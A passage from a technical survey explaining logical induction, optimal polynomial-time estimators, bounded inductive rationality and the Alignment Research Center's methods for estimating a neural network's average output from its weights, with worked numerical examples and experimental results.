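Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes account of every pattern that a fast program can find. It replaces the prediction rules with programs that bet on mathematical sentences and uses the market prices of those bets as probabilities.

Suppose the sentences have the form "this network outputs t on input n", where the network is an agent, input n is a task, and t is the agent's final answer, yes or no. Task n takes 2^n forward passes, and the agent can keep notes in a file of unlimited size. The growing length matters because the betting programs in the theory get more time every day. If each task took one forward pass of a hundred billion steps, a program with n² steps on day n could run the whole pass from about day 316,000, so it could compute the answer instead of predicting it.

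The facts come from a deductive process, a program that adds sentences to a list of established truths day by day. Here the program runs the network and adds each task's answer when that task's last forward pass finishes. It also adds simple logical facts, such as "task 40 ends in yes or no, and not both". At 1,000 forward passes a day, task 10 takes about a day, task 20 about three years and task 30 about 3,000 years.

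Every day the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise.

A trader is a program that places orders at these prices. Its running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Each day it produces a strategy, which gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. The function must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. One simple trader compares the prices of "task 40 ends in yes" and "it is false that task 40 doesn't end in yes". These sentences mean the same thing, so the trader buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in proportion to the difference in price.

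Most of a trader's shares concern unfinished tasks, so their value is not yet settled. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every way of labeling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the truths established so far. They call each labeling a world, and a trader's cash and shares have a definite value in each one. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all the worlds still possible on each day, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

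Suppose a share of "task 40 ends in yes" costs 20 cents and a share of "task 40 ends in no" costs 30 cents. A trader buys ten of each for $5. Once the list contains the fact that exactly one of the statements is true, the shares are worth $10 in every remaining world. The $5 gain counts from that day, even though computing the answer at 1,000 passes a day would take about three million years. If similar mispricings kept occurring, the trader could repeat this without limit, so they must eventually stop in a market that meets the criterion.

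Unlike the Dutch book argument, the criterion lets the market lose to a trader who has done more calculation, provided its losses are bounded.

### Setting the prices

For any deductive process, Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program that produces prices meeting the criterion. On day n it works as follows:

1. It lists traders by going through every pairing of a program with a time limit. A program that fails to produce a valid strategy in time makes no trade. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list, and trader number k may start on day k.
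2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down each copy's orders so that the copy can't lose more than its budget in any world still possible.
3. It adds all the orders together into one combined trader, multiplying those of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the copies' losses can't add up to more than $2.
4. It finds prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

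Suitable prices for the fourth step always exist. The proof adjusts any set of prices by raising each one by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or lowering it by the number it would sell, and cutting off the result at 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, and none of these can make a profit. The program tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to such a point.

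The combined trader's total gains are less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, so they never reach $1. Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. A copy with a large enough budget would make the same trades and also gain without limit. The combined trader includes a fixed fraction of that copy and can lose at most $2 from the other copies, so it would gain without limit. This contradicts the $1 bound, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

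A market with one sentence and two traders shows how this extends the two-rule calculation. At price p, one trader orders 0.9 − p shares per dollar of its stake and the other orders 0.5 − p, where a negative order is a sale. With equal stakes, their orders cancel at a price of 0.70. If the first trader's stake is 39.7 times as large, they cancel at 0.89, the figure Bayes' rule gave. The full construction goes further because a trader need not predict the output. The trader that buys the cheaper of two equivalent sentences improves the prices without any information about task 40.

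### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems apply to every market that meets the criterion, and most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked the property in question, some efficient trader could exploit them. For example, the price of each sentence must converge, because if it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it when it was high. The trader would make at least 20 cents on every swing and never hold more than one share.

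The prices the market settles on are coherent. If the price of a provable sentence settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining 5 cents each time. If "yes" settled at 50 cents, "no" at 40 cents and "yes or no" at $1, a trader could buy the first two and sell the third every day, keeping 10 cents each time. Since no program can compute coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic, the market only approaches these settled prices.

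Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee. A program that gave every sentence a probability of 0 until someone proved it would also eventually give every theorem a probability of 1. Garrabrant and colleagues' main claim is that their method's probabilities become reasonable long before anyone finds the proofs.

Suppose the network answers yes on every even-numbered task, though nobody has proved this. A fast program can list the sentences "task 2 ends in yes", "task 4 ends in yes" and so on, and finishing each task proves its sentence. The theorem on provable patterns implies that, as n grows through the even numbers, the price of "task n ends in yes" on day n approaches 1. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the result, collect $1 and start again. The trader would never risk more than a dollar and would gain at least 5 cents each time. The wait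 may last millions of years, but the criterion doesn't limit how long a trader can take.

The same kind of guarantee applies to relationships between sentences, even before anyone knows the agent's answer. If the agent could also refuse a task, the day-n prices of "yes", "no" and "refuses" for task n would eventually add up to about $1. If a filter in the network always forces a refusal when it turns on, the price of "refuses" would end up at least as high as the price of "the filter turns on".

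Often the answers have a stable frequency but no exact pattern. Suppose 90 percent of the odd-numbered tasks end in yes, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can select an infinite subset of them with a different long-run proportion. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence pseudorandom and prove that the price for each new task approaches 90 cents. If the price kept dropping to 85 cents, a trader could buy at that price and gain about 5 cents per share on average, limiting its risk by holding at most one unsettled share at a time. The 90-cent price is close to the answer the two-rule calculation gave, but nobody had to supply the 0.9 in advance.

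The order of the tasks still matters. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single distant digit of pi decides every sentence in a cluster. If the tasks come in such clusters and the fourth is all yes, at least 90 percent of the first 1,111 answers are yes. If the fifth is then all no, that share falls to 10 percent or less by the end of the cluster. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should say 0.5 throughout, but her predictions will look badly calibrated most of the time. A stronger version of the theorem shows that the market's prices approach 0.5 in such cases.

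For the same reason, the calibration theorems are conditional. Among sentences given a probability near 80 percent, the share that are true converges to about 80 percent if it converges at all. Without assuming convergence, Garrabrant and colleagues still prove that the average error shrinks to zero on predictions spaced far enough apart that each result arrives before the next prediction. An owner checking her own record should therefore count a cluster of linked tasks as roughly one test.

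The method also handles runs with no step limit, for which no program can always find the answer. Suppose an agent never deletes a backup, but this cannot be proved. The probability of "the agent will delete a backup" then stays above 0 even in the limit. But the probability on day n of "the agent will delete a backup within t(n) steps" approaches 0 for any computable time limit t(n), however fast it grows. For most decisions, the owner needs the probability with a time limit.

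General claims are harder to confirm. If every task ends in yes but no proof shows that they all do, the price of "every task ends in yes" never approaches $1, however many results come in. The prior of Hutter and colleagues can become certain in such cases, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

### What the theorems leave out

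None of these theorems restricts the price on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices arbitrarily on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. Someone could set every price to 0 on each of the first million days, and every theorem would still hold. An owner who has to decide on day 30 can't cite the criterion as a reason to trust that day's price.

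A program also can't calculate in general how long to wait for the price of a provable sentence to get close to $1. Suppose it could give, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price would be within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. It could then determine whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price was outside the margin after that day. For arithmetic, no program can do this. An owner who asks only about calculations of known length avoids this obstacle, but the theorems still don't provide a date. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly objects that the theory doesn't estimate how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

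The construction is also too slow to be practical. To test one candidate set of prices, it checks the combined trader's gains under every assignment of true and false to the sentences being traded. Sixty sentences have about 10^18 such assignments, and the construction may have to test a huge number of candidates. It also cannot prioritize the question the owner cares about, because it works through all traders and all sentences in a fixed order.

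The method's most disappointing limit for someone who holds the weights is that it makes no special use of them. The market maker receives only numbered sentences, with facts such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true". A trader can use the weights only if they are written into its program. On a list of programs ordered by length, one that contains a hundred billion weights comes so late that the method would never reach it in practice. The owner could put such a trader at the front, but the theory doesn't explain how to write it, so someone still has to work out what the weights imply about the outputs.

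Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run but resembles practical methods that combine many predictors. They suggest choosing a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, then searching for approximately stable prices with the kind of optimization used to train neural networks. When they proposed this, nobody had tested how well the result would respect logical patterns. The traders that look for inconsistencies seem the most promising for a network's owner, because checking whether the probabilities of related outputs are consistent takes little computation.

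### The best estimate in limited time

Another approach defines the right probability as the best one a fast program could give. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, introduces this with a car whose license plate reads 7614829. A friend who is no better at mental arithmetic offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. About 6 percent of whole numbers near this size are prime. This one is odd and isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the probability by factors of 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 22 percent. At 10 to 1, a bet that the number is prime is worth taking at any probability above 1/11, or about 9 percent. The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses, but it was a good one given the time available.

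Kosoy starts from a set of questions, a probability distribution over them, and a measure of their size, which can grow. An estimator is a program that returns a number for each question in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. If f(x) is 1 when the answer to question x is yes and 0 when it is no, an estimator P is optimal if every rival Q with the same kind of time limit satisfies

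average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε

where ε shrinks toward zero as the questions get larger. So no fast program has a noticeably lower mean squared error on large questions.

For a single output, the forward pass is a fast program that gives the exact answer, so it is the optimal estimator and has zero error. The definition is more informative for search questions, which have no known fast method. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography relies), then for some questions the optimal estimate is always 1/2, so someone with all the information that determines the answer could still do no better than a coin toss in the time allowed.

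These estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. When an optimal estimator returns values between 0.7 and 0.8 on a large enough share of questions, the answer to those questions is yes about 70 to 80 percent of the time. Estimates for mutually exclusive answers can be added, and Kosoy proves versions of the rules for conditional probability and for independent events. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem also agree closely on average. This improves on the philosophers' repairs of the probability axioms, which allowed one person to give an output a probability of 0.75 and another to give it 0.2. However, one has to choose the distribution of questions first, and another distribution may have a different optimal estimator, so the problem of choosing a reference class remains as the problem of choosing a distribution.

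Kosoy gives two ways of obtaining an optimal estimator. In the first, the estimator is given a short "advice" string for each size of question, containing the best program of limited length. This works for every problem, but finding the string may take enormous computation or be impossible. The second applies when one can quickly generate questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. The estimator then tries every program up to a certain length on the solved examples, keeps the one with the smallest squared error and runs it on the new question. For programs of up to 20 bits, this requires testing about two million programs on 160,000 solved examples.

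Like the metanetworks in the previous section, the second construction learns from solved cases, but it is slow and exhaustive. Both depend on the new question coming from the same distribution as the solved ones. An owner can generate solved examples by running her network, but only for questions small enough to settle. As with logical induction, the guarantee applies to averages and large sizes, so she can't use it to tell how good the estimate is for a particular question.

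### Learning from decisions

Probabilities matter to the owner because she has to act on them, and one can also build a theory of limited reasoning directly from actions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that makes a series of choices. In each round the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1, and then receives the actual reward. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given.

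Their criterion has two parts. First, her estimates must not exceed her rewards on average in the long run. Second, she must fairly consider every hypothesis in some large set, such as everything a program can compute within a given time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. If it keeps promising more than she estimates, she must follow its recommendation in infinitely many test rounds. She may keep rejecting it only if the total reward minus the total promised in those tests falls without limit.

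Suppose that in each round the network's owner can use the network, which earns $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, or take a sure payment that varies from round to round. As before, 90 percent of the answers are yes and no efficient method can predict which. The criterion works on her choices as follows:

1. One hypothesis recommends using the network and promises 95 cents. It falls short by 5 cents per test on average, so after 1,000 tests its record is about −$50, and she may keep rejecting it.
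2. Another recommends the network and promises 89 cents. It earns a cent more than it promises on average, so its record rises, and she can reject it only finitely often. Her estimate must therefore reach at least 89 cents, and similar hypotheses push it as close to 90 cents as one likes.
3. A third recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. It always keeps its promise, so her estimate must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment.
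4. Because her estimates can't exceed her rewards on average, she must actually earn the better of the two amounts. She can do so only by using the network when the sure payment is below 90 cents and taking the payment when it is above, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The 90 cents thus comes from her choices, without anyone assigning a probability. Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents with limited computing power can meet the criterion, and that such agents avoid Dutch books in the limit. They acknowledge that the criterion doesn't determine what odds to accept on an unproved conjecture today, and argue that no theory could. If the digits of pi are unpredictable, a rational agent must eventually treat them as even bets, but she need not start that way.

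The main difficulty in applying this to safety is that testing "use the network" means using it and taking the consequences. In logical induction, by contrast, a trader can gain from a finished calculation without anyone using the network. The tests can become very rare, but they must continue as long as the hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate. If one bad answer could cause irreversible harm, the owner should rely on calculations or simulated runs instead.

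### When the network can read the forecast

A forecast can affect the output it is about. Suppose on task n the network receives the market's day-n price for "task n ends in yes" and answers yes exactly when that price is below 80 cents. A logically omniscient reasoner could not set this price correctly, because her certainty in either answer would make the network give the other.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for a sequence of sentences like this, the price approaches 80 cents. If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy, and if it were clearly higher, they would sell. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it will fall on. Sentences like this are why traders' orders have to change continuously with the price. If a trader could buy one share at any price below 80 cents and sell one at any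 other price, no price would balance its orders.

Oesterheld and colleagues treat the same problem as a choice between two options. One pays 1/2 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the sure option in this situation and 0 otherwise. An agent who could predict her own choice perfectly would want to make the opposite one. But an agent who meets their criterion learns to take the sure 1/2 and to expect 1/2, because the other option pays nothing whenever she picks it.

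These cases are artificial, but related ones arise whenever two programs can inspect each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. With a limited search, FairBot either finds the proof or doesn't. The survey presents logical induction as one way to assign something like a probability to a statement that a program has not yet proved or refuted. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) covers learning among several agents, in which a predictor consults an oracle, an idealized source of answers, whose answers must match what that same predictor would compute. The proof that such an oracle exists uses a fixed point, much as the market maker does when it sets prices that depend on trades that depend on the prices.

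The easiest remedy is for the network's owner to keep her forecast out of anything the network reads. This works unless the network can derive the forecast itself, which it might do if her method is public and takes little compute.

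## Estimating a network's average output from its weights

Logical induction lets a trader profit from studying a network's weights, but the theory doesn't explain how to write such a trader. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, has developed a more direct way to estimate a network's average output without running the network on any input. The method starts with a formula for the distribution of inputs, such as a bell curve, and calculates how each layer changes that distribution. Tracking the distribution exactly would take far too much computation in a large network, so the method relies on guesses wherever the relationship between two quantities hasn't been calculated.

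### The presumption of independence

People usually assume that two quantities are independent until they find a reason to link them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this default the presumption of independence. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way informally. If A has probability 0.2, B has probability 0.3 and there is no known connection between them, the default estimate of the probability that both occur is 0.06. Similarly, the default estimate of the average of XY is the average of X times the average of Y.

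Their main example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A whole number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x to one million gives about 6,250 pairs. The real count is 8,169, and one can get closer to it by noticing connections:

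1. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too. This doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime and raises the estimate to 12,500.
2. A prime x above 3 isn't divisible by 3, so x + 2 is divisible by 3 half the time instead of a third of the time. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4, to about 9,370.
3. The same reasoning for 5 multiplies it by 15/16, to about 8,780.
4. Continuing through all the larger primes gives about 8,250, which is within 1 percent of the real count.

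The doubling argument is valid, but it moved the estimate further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues don't expect even an ideal reasoner to avoid this, because one true consideration can mislead until others balance it. They add that someone who looks for misleading arguments can usually find them. If a developer gives a network's owner an estimate, the owner should therefore ask which connections the developer looked for, as well as whether each argument is sound.

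A missed connection can also make an estimate completely wrong. For pairs x and x + 1, the same default predicts thousands of pairs of primes below a million, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. In fact, the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one number in each pair is even. The probability of 1 accounts for chance but not for the possibility of an overlooked connection, so anyone who bets on a figure like this has to allow for that separately.

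An estimate can depend heavily on which connections it takes into account. Gabriel Wu's 2025 thesis on these methods, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, estimates the number of completed Sudoku grids, which is about 7 × 10^21. Treating all 27 rules (one for each row, column and box) as independent gives 0.00003 grids. Filling every box correctly and then treating the rows and columns as independent gives 15,218. But rows that cross the same three boxes are strongly related. Counting exactly how often all three such rows are correct together, doing the same for columns, and then treating these groups as independent gives about 6.7 × 10^21.

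### Heuristic estimators

Christiano and colleagues would like a program that makes such estimates reliably. A heuristic estimator takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It returns a number even without any arguments and revises that number as arguments arrive, whereas a proof checker gives no answer until it receives a valid proof, which then settles the question.

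Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have. Its estimate of a known constant should be that constant, and its estimate for X + Y should be its estimate for X plus its estimate for Y. Given a proof that X is at least zero, it should never return a negative estimate for X. Irrelevant arguments shouldn't affect its estimates, and neither should the order or repetition of arguments. It should also presume that two quantities are independent when no argument links them. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

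Simple rules can fail the requirements on this list. An owner who knows only that the minimum of h1 − h2 lies between −1.1 and −0.8 might guess the midpoint, −0.95. But if an estimator always returns the midpoint of the proved bounds, and nobody can prove anything about whether A or B is true, then it gives "both", "only A", "only B" and "neither" a probability of 1/2 each, and these add up to 2 instead of 1.

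The presumption of independence is useful for networks because it avoids the worst-case assumptions that made the proofs of average performance so weak. Suppose an explanation of a network leaves 10,000 mismatches, each of size 0.001. A proof has to allow for a total error of 10. If the mismatches are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical total is about 0.1, though it isn't guaranteed to be that small.

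An estimate of a network's average output is mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the weights and never assumes that unseen cases resemble seen ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) contrasts this with sampling, using a network that takes n yes-or-no values and so has 2^n possible inputs. Suppose the default estimate of its average output is 0, and the network then returns 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2^n, because the tests reveal only those 100 terms of the average. If the network does always return 1, the estimator needs an argument that explains why. The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and relies on examples like this one.

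### The small network's average output

The small network from the first section shows how such an estimate works and how it goes wrong. Its equations are h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(0.6 x1 + 0.8 x2) and y = ReLU(h1 − h2). Suppose again that both inputs are independent draws from the standard bell curve, so that the sum inside each hidden unit follows the same curve. The crudest estimate of the average of y takes four steps:

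1. The average of ReLU(z) over a standard bell curve is the integral of z·e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) from 0 to infinity, which is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. This is the mean of h1 and of h2.
2. The average of z² is 1, and half of it comes from positive z, so the average of ReLU(z)² is 0.5. Each hidden unit's variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.
3. Call the difference d = h1 − h2. Its mean is 0. If the units are independent, its variance is 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, and its standard deviation is 0.826.
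4. If d is also Gaussian, the average of ReLU(d) is its standard deviation times 0.399, or 0.329.

But h1 and h2 both depend on x1, so they tend to be large together. Their covariance, the average of their product minus the product of their averages, measures this. Let t be the angle between the weight directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so that cos t = 0.6, sin t = 0.8 and t = 0.927 radians. Averaging the product over the directions in which both units are on gives

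(sin t + (π − t) cos t)/(2π) = (0.8 + 2.214 × 0.6)/6.283 = 0.339

The covariance is therefore 0.339 − 0.159 = 0.180. Including it lowers the variance of d to 0.682 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322 and the standard deviation to 0.568. If we still treat d as Gaussian, the average output is 0.568 × 0.399 = 0.227.

For a network this small, we can also compute the exact value. We can describe each input by its distance r from the origin and its direction φ, the angle from the x1 axis. Every direction is equally likely, and the average of r is √(π/2), or about 1.253, in every direction.

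1. For φ between −π/2 and t − π/2, only h1 is on, so y = r cos φ. The integral of cos φ over these directions is 1 − cos t = 0.4.
2. For φ between t − π/2 and t/2, both units are on and h1 is larger, so y = r (cos φ − cos(φ − t)). The integral of the bracket is 2 sin(t/2) + cos t − 1 = 0.494.
3. In all other directions y is 0. The two integrals add up to 2 sin(t/2) = 0.894.
4. Dividing by the full circle, 2π, and multiplying by 1.253 gives sin(t/2)/√(2π) = 0.447 × 0.399 = 0.178.

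Including the covariance removed about two-thirds of the error. The remaining gap, from 0.227 to 0.178, exists because d isn't Gaussian. It is exactly 0 whenever both hidden units are off, which happens 35 percent of the time, and large values are more common than in a Gaussian with the same variance. Higher cumulants measure such departures. The third cumulant of d is zero because d is symmetric about zero. The fourth is the average of d⁴ minus three times the squared variance, or 0.533 − 0.312 = 0.221. Dividing this by 24 times the squared variance gives a correction of 9 percent, which lowers the estimate to 0.206.

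The last column of this table shows how many random forward passes would give the same typical error.

| Estimate | Average of y | Equivalent number of random runs |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances, hidden units independent | 0.329 | 6 |
| With their covariance | 0.227 | 56 |
| With the fourth cumulant of d | 0.206 | 165 |
| Exact | 0.178 | |

The sixth-order correction lowers the estimate only to 0.205, so adding terms improves it slowly here. With just two hidden units, d can be far from Gaussian. In a wide layer, each sum combines many small contributions, so it is usually much closer to Gaussian and the corrections shrink faster.

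### Carrying cumulants through a wide network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to cumulants of any order. Formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU's output date back to at least 1999, and several groups had already passed covariances through networks. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed a method that uses higher cumulants, called cumulant propagation, but they did not propose the adjustments that make it accurate.

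The networks are MLPs of width n, with n inputs, n outputs and n units in each hidden layer. Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, as at the start of training, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. The algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over all inputs. Wu and colleagues average over weights only when measuring the algorithm's typical squared error.

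A first-order cumulant is a mean, and a second-order cumulant is a covariance, or a variance when it pairs a unit with itself. A third-order cumulant is the part of the average of a three-way product that the means and covariances don't account for, and higher orders follow the same pattern. For a Gaussian, all cumulants above the second order are zero. A layer of 256 units has 256 means, 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order ones and about 4 billion fourth-order ones, counting each ordering of the units separately. The algorithm therefore tracks cumulants only up to some order K.

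Matrix multiplication is the easy part, because the cumulants of its inputs exactly determine the cumulants of its outputs. For example, the variance of h1 − h2 is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. In general, the calculation uses one copy of the weight matrix for each unit in the cumulant, so a second-order cumulant needs two copies and a third-order one needs three.

At each ReLU, the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials suited to the bell curve. For a standard Gaussian z it begins

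ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5 z + 0.199 (z² − 1) − 0.017 (z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

Cutting the sum off after any term leaves the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error. The polynomials are uncorrelated with one another under the bell curve, which makes covariances simple to compute. If the sums inside two units have correlation ρ, the covariance of the units' outputs is

0.25 ρ + 0.080 ρ² + 0.007 ρ⁴ + …

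For the small network, ρ is 0.6, and the terms are 0.150, 0.029 and 0.001, which add up to the 0.180 found above. The coefficients change when a unit's sum has a different mean or variance. When third- or higher-order cumulants aren't zero, the formula gains a term for each way of linking the units through those cumulants. Wu and colleagues track these terms by drawing them as diagrams, and the algorithm drops the ones that should be small.

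The naive version of this method fails when the same unit appears more than once in a cumulant. Two different units in a random layer of width n typically have a correlation of around 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256, so the first term of the series is within about 2 percent of the full sum and gets more accurate as the network gets wider. But a unit's correlation with itself is always 1, so the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, which is 27 percent too low at any width.

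On the small network, this mistake happens to give exactly the right answer. It makes each hidden unit's variance 0.25 and their covariance 0.15, so the variance of d is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.30 = 0.20 and the estimate is 0.447 × 0.399 = 0.178. The errors in the variances cancel the error from treating d as Gaussian. One network is therefore a poor test of a method. Across many random networks, Wu and colleagues found that the error of the naive version stopped shrinking as width grew, and that version was no longer competitive with sampling.

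They fix this by expanding the powers of ReLU as well as ReLU itself. The average of ReLU(z)² is 0.5, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.159, gives the correct variance of 0.341 without any series. They call the cumulants of such powers power cumulants, and use them to compute every cumulant in which a unit repeats. When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one extra number, the sum of the next-order cumulants in which the units come in matching pairs. For K = 1, this number is the total variance of the layer.

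With K = 2 the whole procedure is short:

1. Start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every input, and no covariance between inputs.
2. At each weight matrix, update the means and covariances exactly.
3. At each ReLU, treat each unit's sum as Gaussian and calculate the exact mean and variance of its output.
4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of different units by the probability that one is on and then by the probability that the other is on. This is the first term of the series.
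5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, apply the last weight matrix and return the means.

For the small network, K = 1 gives 0.329 and K = 2 gives 0.246. The second figure is slightly worse than the 0.227 above because step 4 uses a covariance of 0.15 instead of 0.180. In a wide random network, the terms that step 4 omits have very little effect on the error.

Most of the speed comes from storing the highest-order cumulants in factorized form. A multiplication table with 256 rows and 256 columns has 65,536 entries, but the 512 numbers along its edges are enough to reconstruct it. Wu and colleagues found that for K of 3 or more, about n^(K−1) numbers can similarly represent all n^K order-K cumulants, and that this remains possible after every step of the algorithm. The factorized version returns the same estimate as the basic one and is about n times faster in wide networks.

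### How long the calculation takes

Sampling sets the standard for speed. A forward pass takes about n² steps per layer, and averaging N random runs gives a mean squared error of about 1/N, so an error of ε² costs about n²/ε² steps. Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about their algorithm, both of which ignore constant factors:

- The basic version achieves a mean squared error of ε² in time n²/ε², the same as sampling.
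- The factorized version achieves it in time n/ε², provided that ε² is no larger than about 1/n².

Both theorems apply to random networks with a fixed number of hidden layers as the width n grows. The target ε² can shrink as the network gets wider, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The proofs require a polynomial activation function. The experiments use ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues believe that with more work the proofs would cover it.

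These running times follow from the number of steps needed for each order. Tracking cumulants up to order K takes about n^(K+1) steps in the basic version and leaves a mean squared error of about 1/n^K. Since K must be a whole number, a target slightly below 1/n² requires K = 3. The basic version then takes n⁴ steps, which is n²/ε², while the factorized version takes n³, which is n/ε². Both versions compare better with sampling when the target is close to the error that K leaves. At exactly 1/n³, where K = 3 is still enough, the basic version is faster than sampling by a factor of n, and the factorized version by a factor of n².

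The error in the theorems is an average over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for a particular network. The theorems also don't give the constants, which could in principle cancel the advantage at any width people use.

### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues therefore tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and with 2 to 12 hidden layers. They compared each estimate with the average of about 17 billion random runs, and repeated every test on five networks. At width 256, the factorized versions compared with sampling as follows, for the same number of arithmetic operations:

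| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Mean squared error around 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Around 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

With one hidden layer the estimates are exact, because the sums inside the hidden units are Gaussian. Errors start at the next ReLU, as they did in the small network, and accumulate from there. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers the mean squared error is at most about (L/n)^K, up to a factor that depends on K. If K = 4, doubling the number of layers would multiply this limit by 16. Their measurements roughly fit this pattern. The error of sampling, by contrast, doesn't grow with depth.

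The error shrinks as the width n grows. In wide networks it fell in proportion to 1/n^K, as the theory predicts, but in narrow ones a higher K sometimes made the estimate worse. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10, not enough to match the estimate from the weights. Results for two other activation functions were similar to those for ReLU. The advantage over sampling was even larger for rare outputs.

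These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and they leave out redundant operations that a more specialized program could avoid. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that, even for random networks, the current programs often take longer than sampling to reach the same error, because nobody has seriously optimized them for real hardware.

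### Why training breaks the method

Few people need to know the average output of an untrained network, and training can create relationships that low-order cumulants miss completely. Suppose three hidden values a, b and c are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and c always equals a times b. Every mean and covariance is the same as for three independent values, and the connection first appears in the third-order cumulant. If the next unit computes ReLU(a + b + c − 2), its output is 1 when all three values are 1 and 0 otherwise. With K = 2, an estimator that treats the values as independent would give an average output of 1/8, but the true average is 1/4.

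Setting K = 3 is enough to capture a third-order relationship. But training could link ten values in the same way, so that only a tenth-order cumulant would reveal the link, and a layer of 256 units has about 10^24 of those. The Alignment Research Center proposes giving the estimator "advice" that identifies the few high-order relationships worth tracking. A second program would build this advice during training, updating it after each change to the weights. The center compares the project to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and this update would be the inductive step.

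Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training selected because it makes the network perform well, plus a random part. If the advice described the structured part, the weights would look like a typical draw from a more specific distribution, and an estimator could handle the random part much as it handles a random network. Wu and colleagues leave this idea to future work.

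The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives a reason to watch training as well as study the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast method can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analyzing them afterwards would be hopeless, but someone who had recorded each piece of structure as it formed could still have an explanation. The center's researchers say they don't fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

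### Attempts on trained networks

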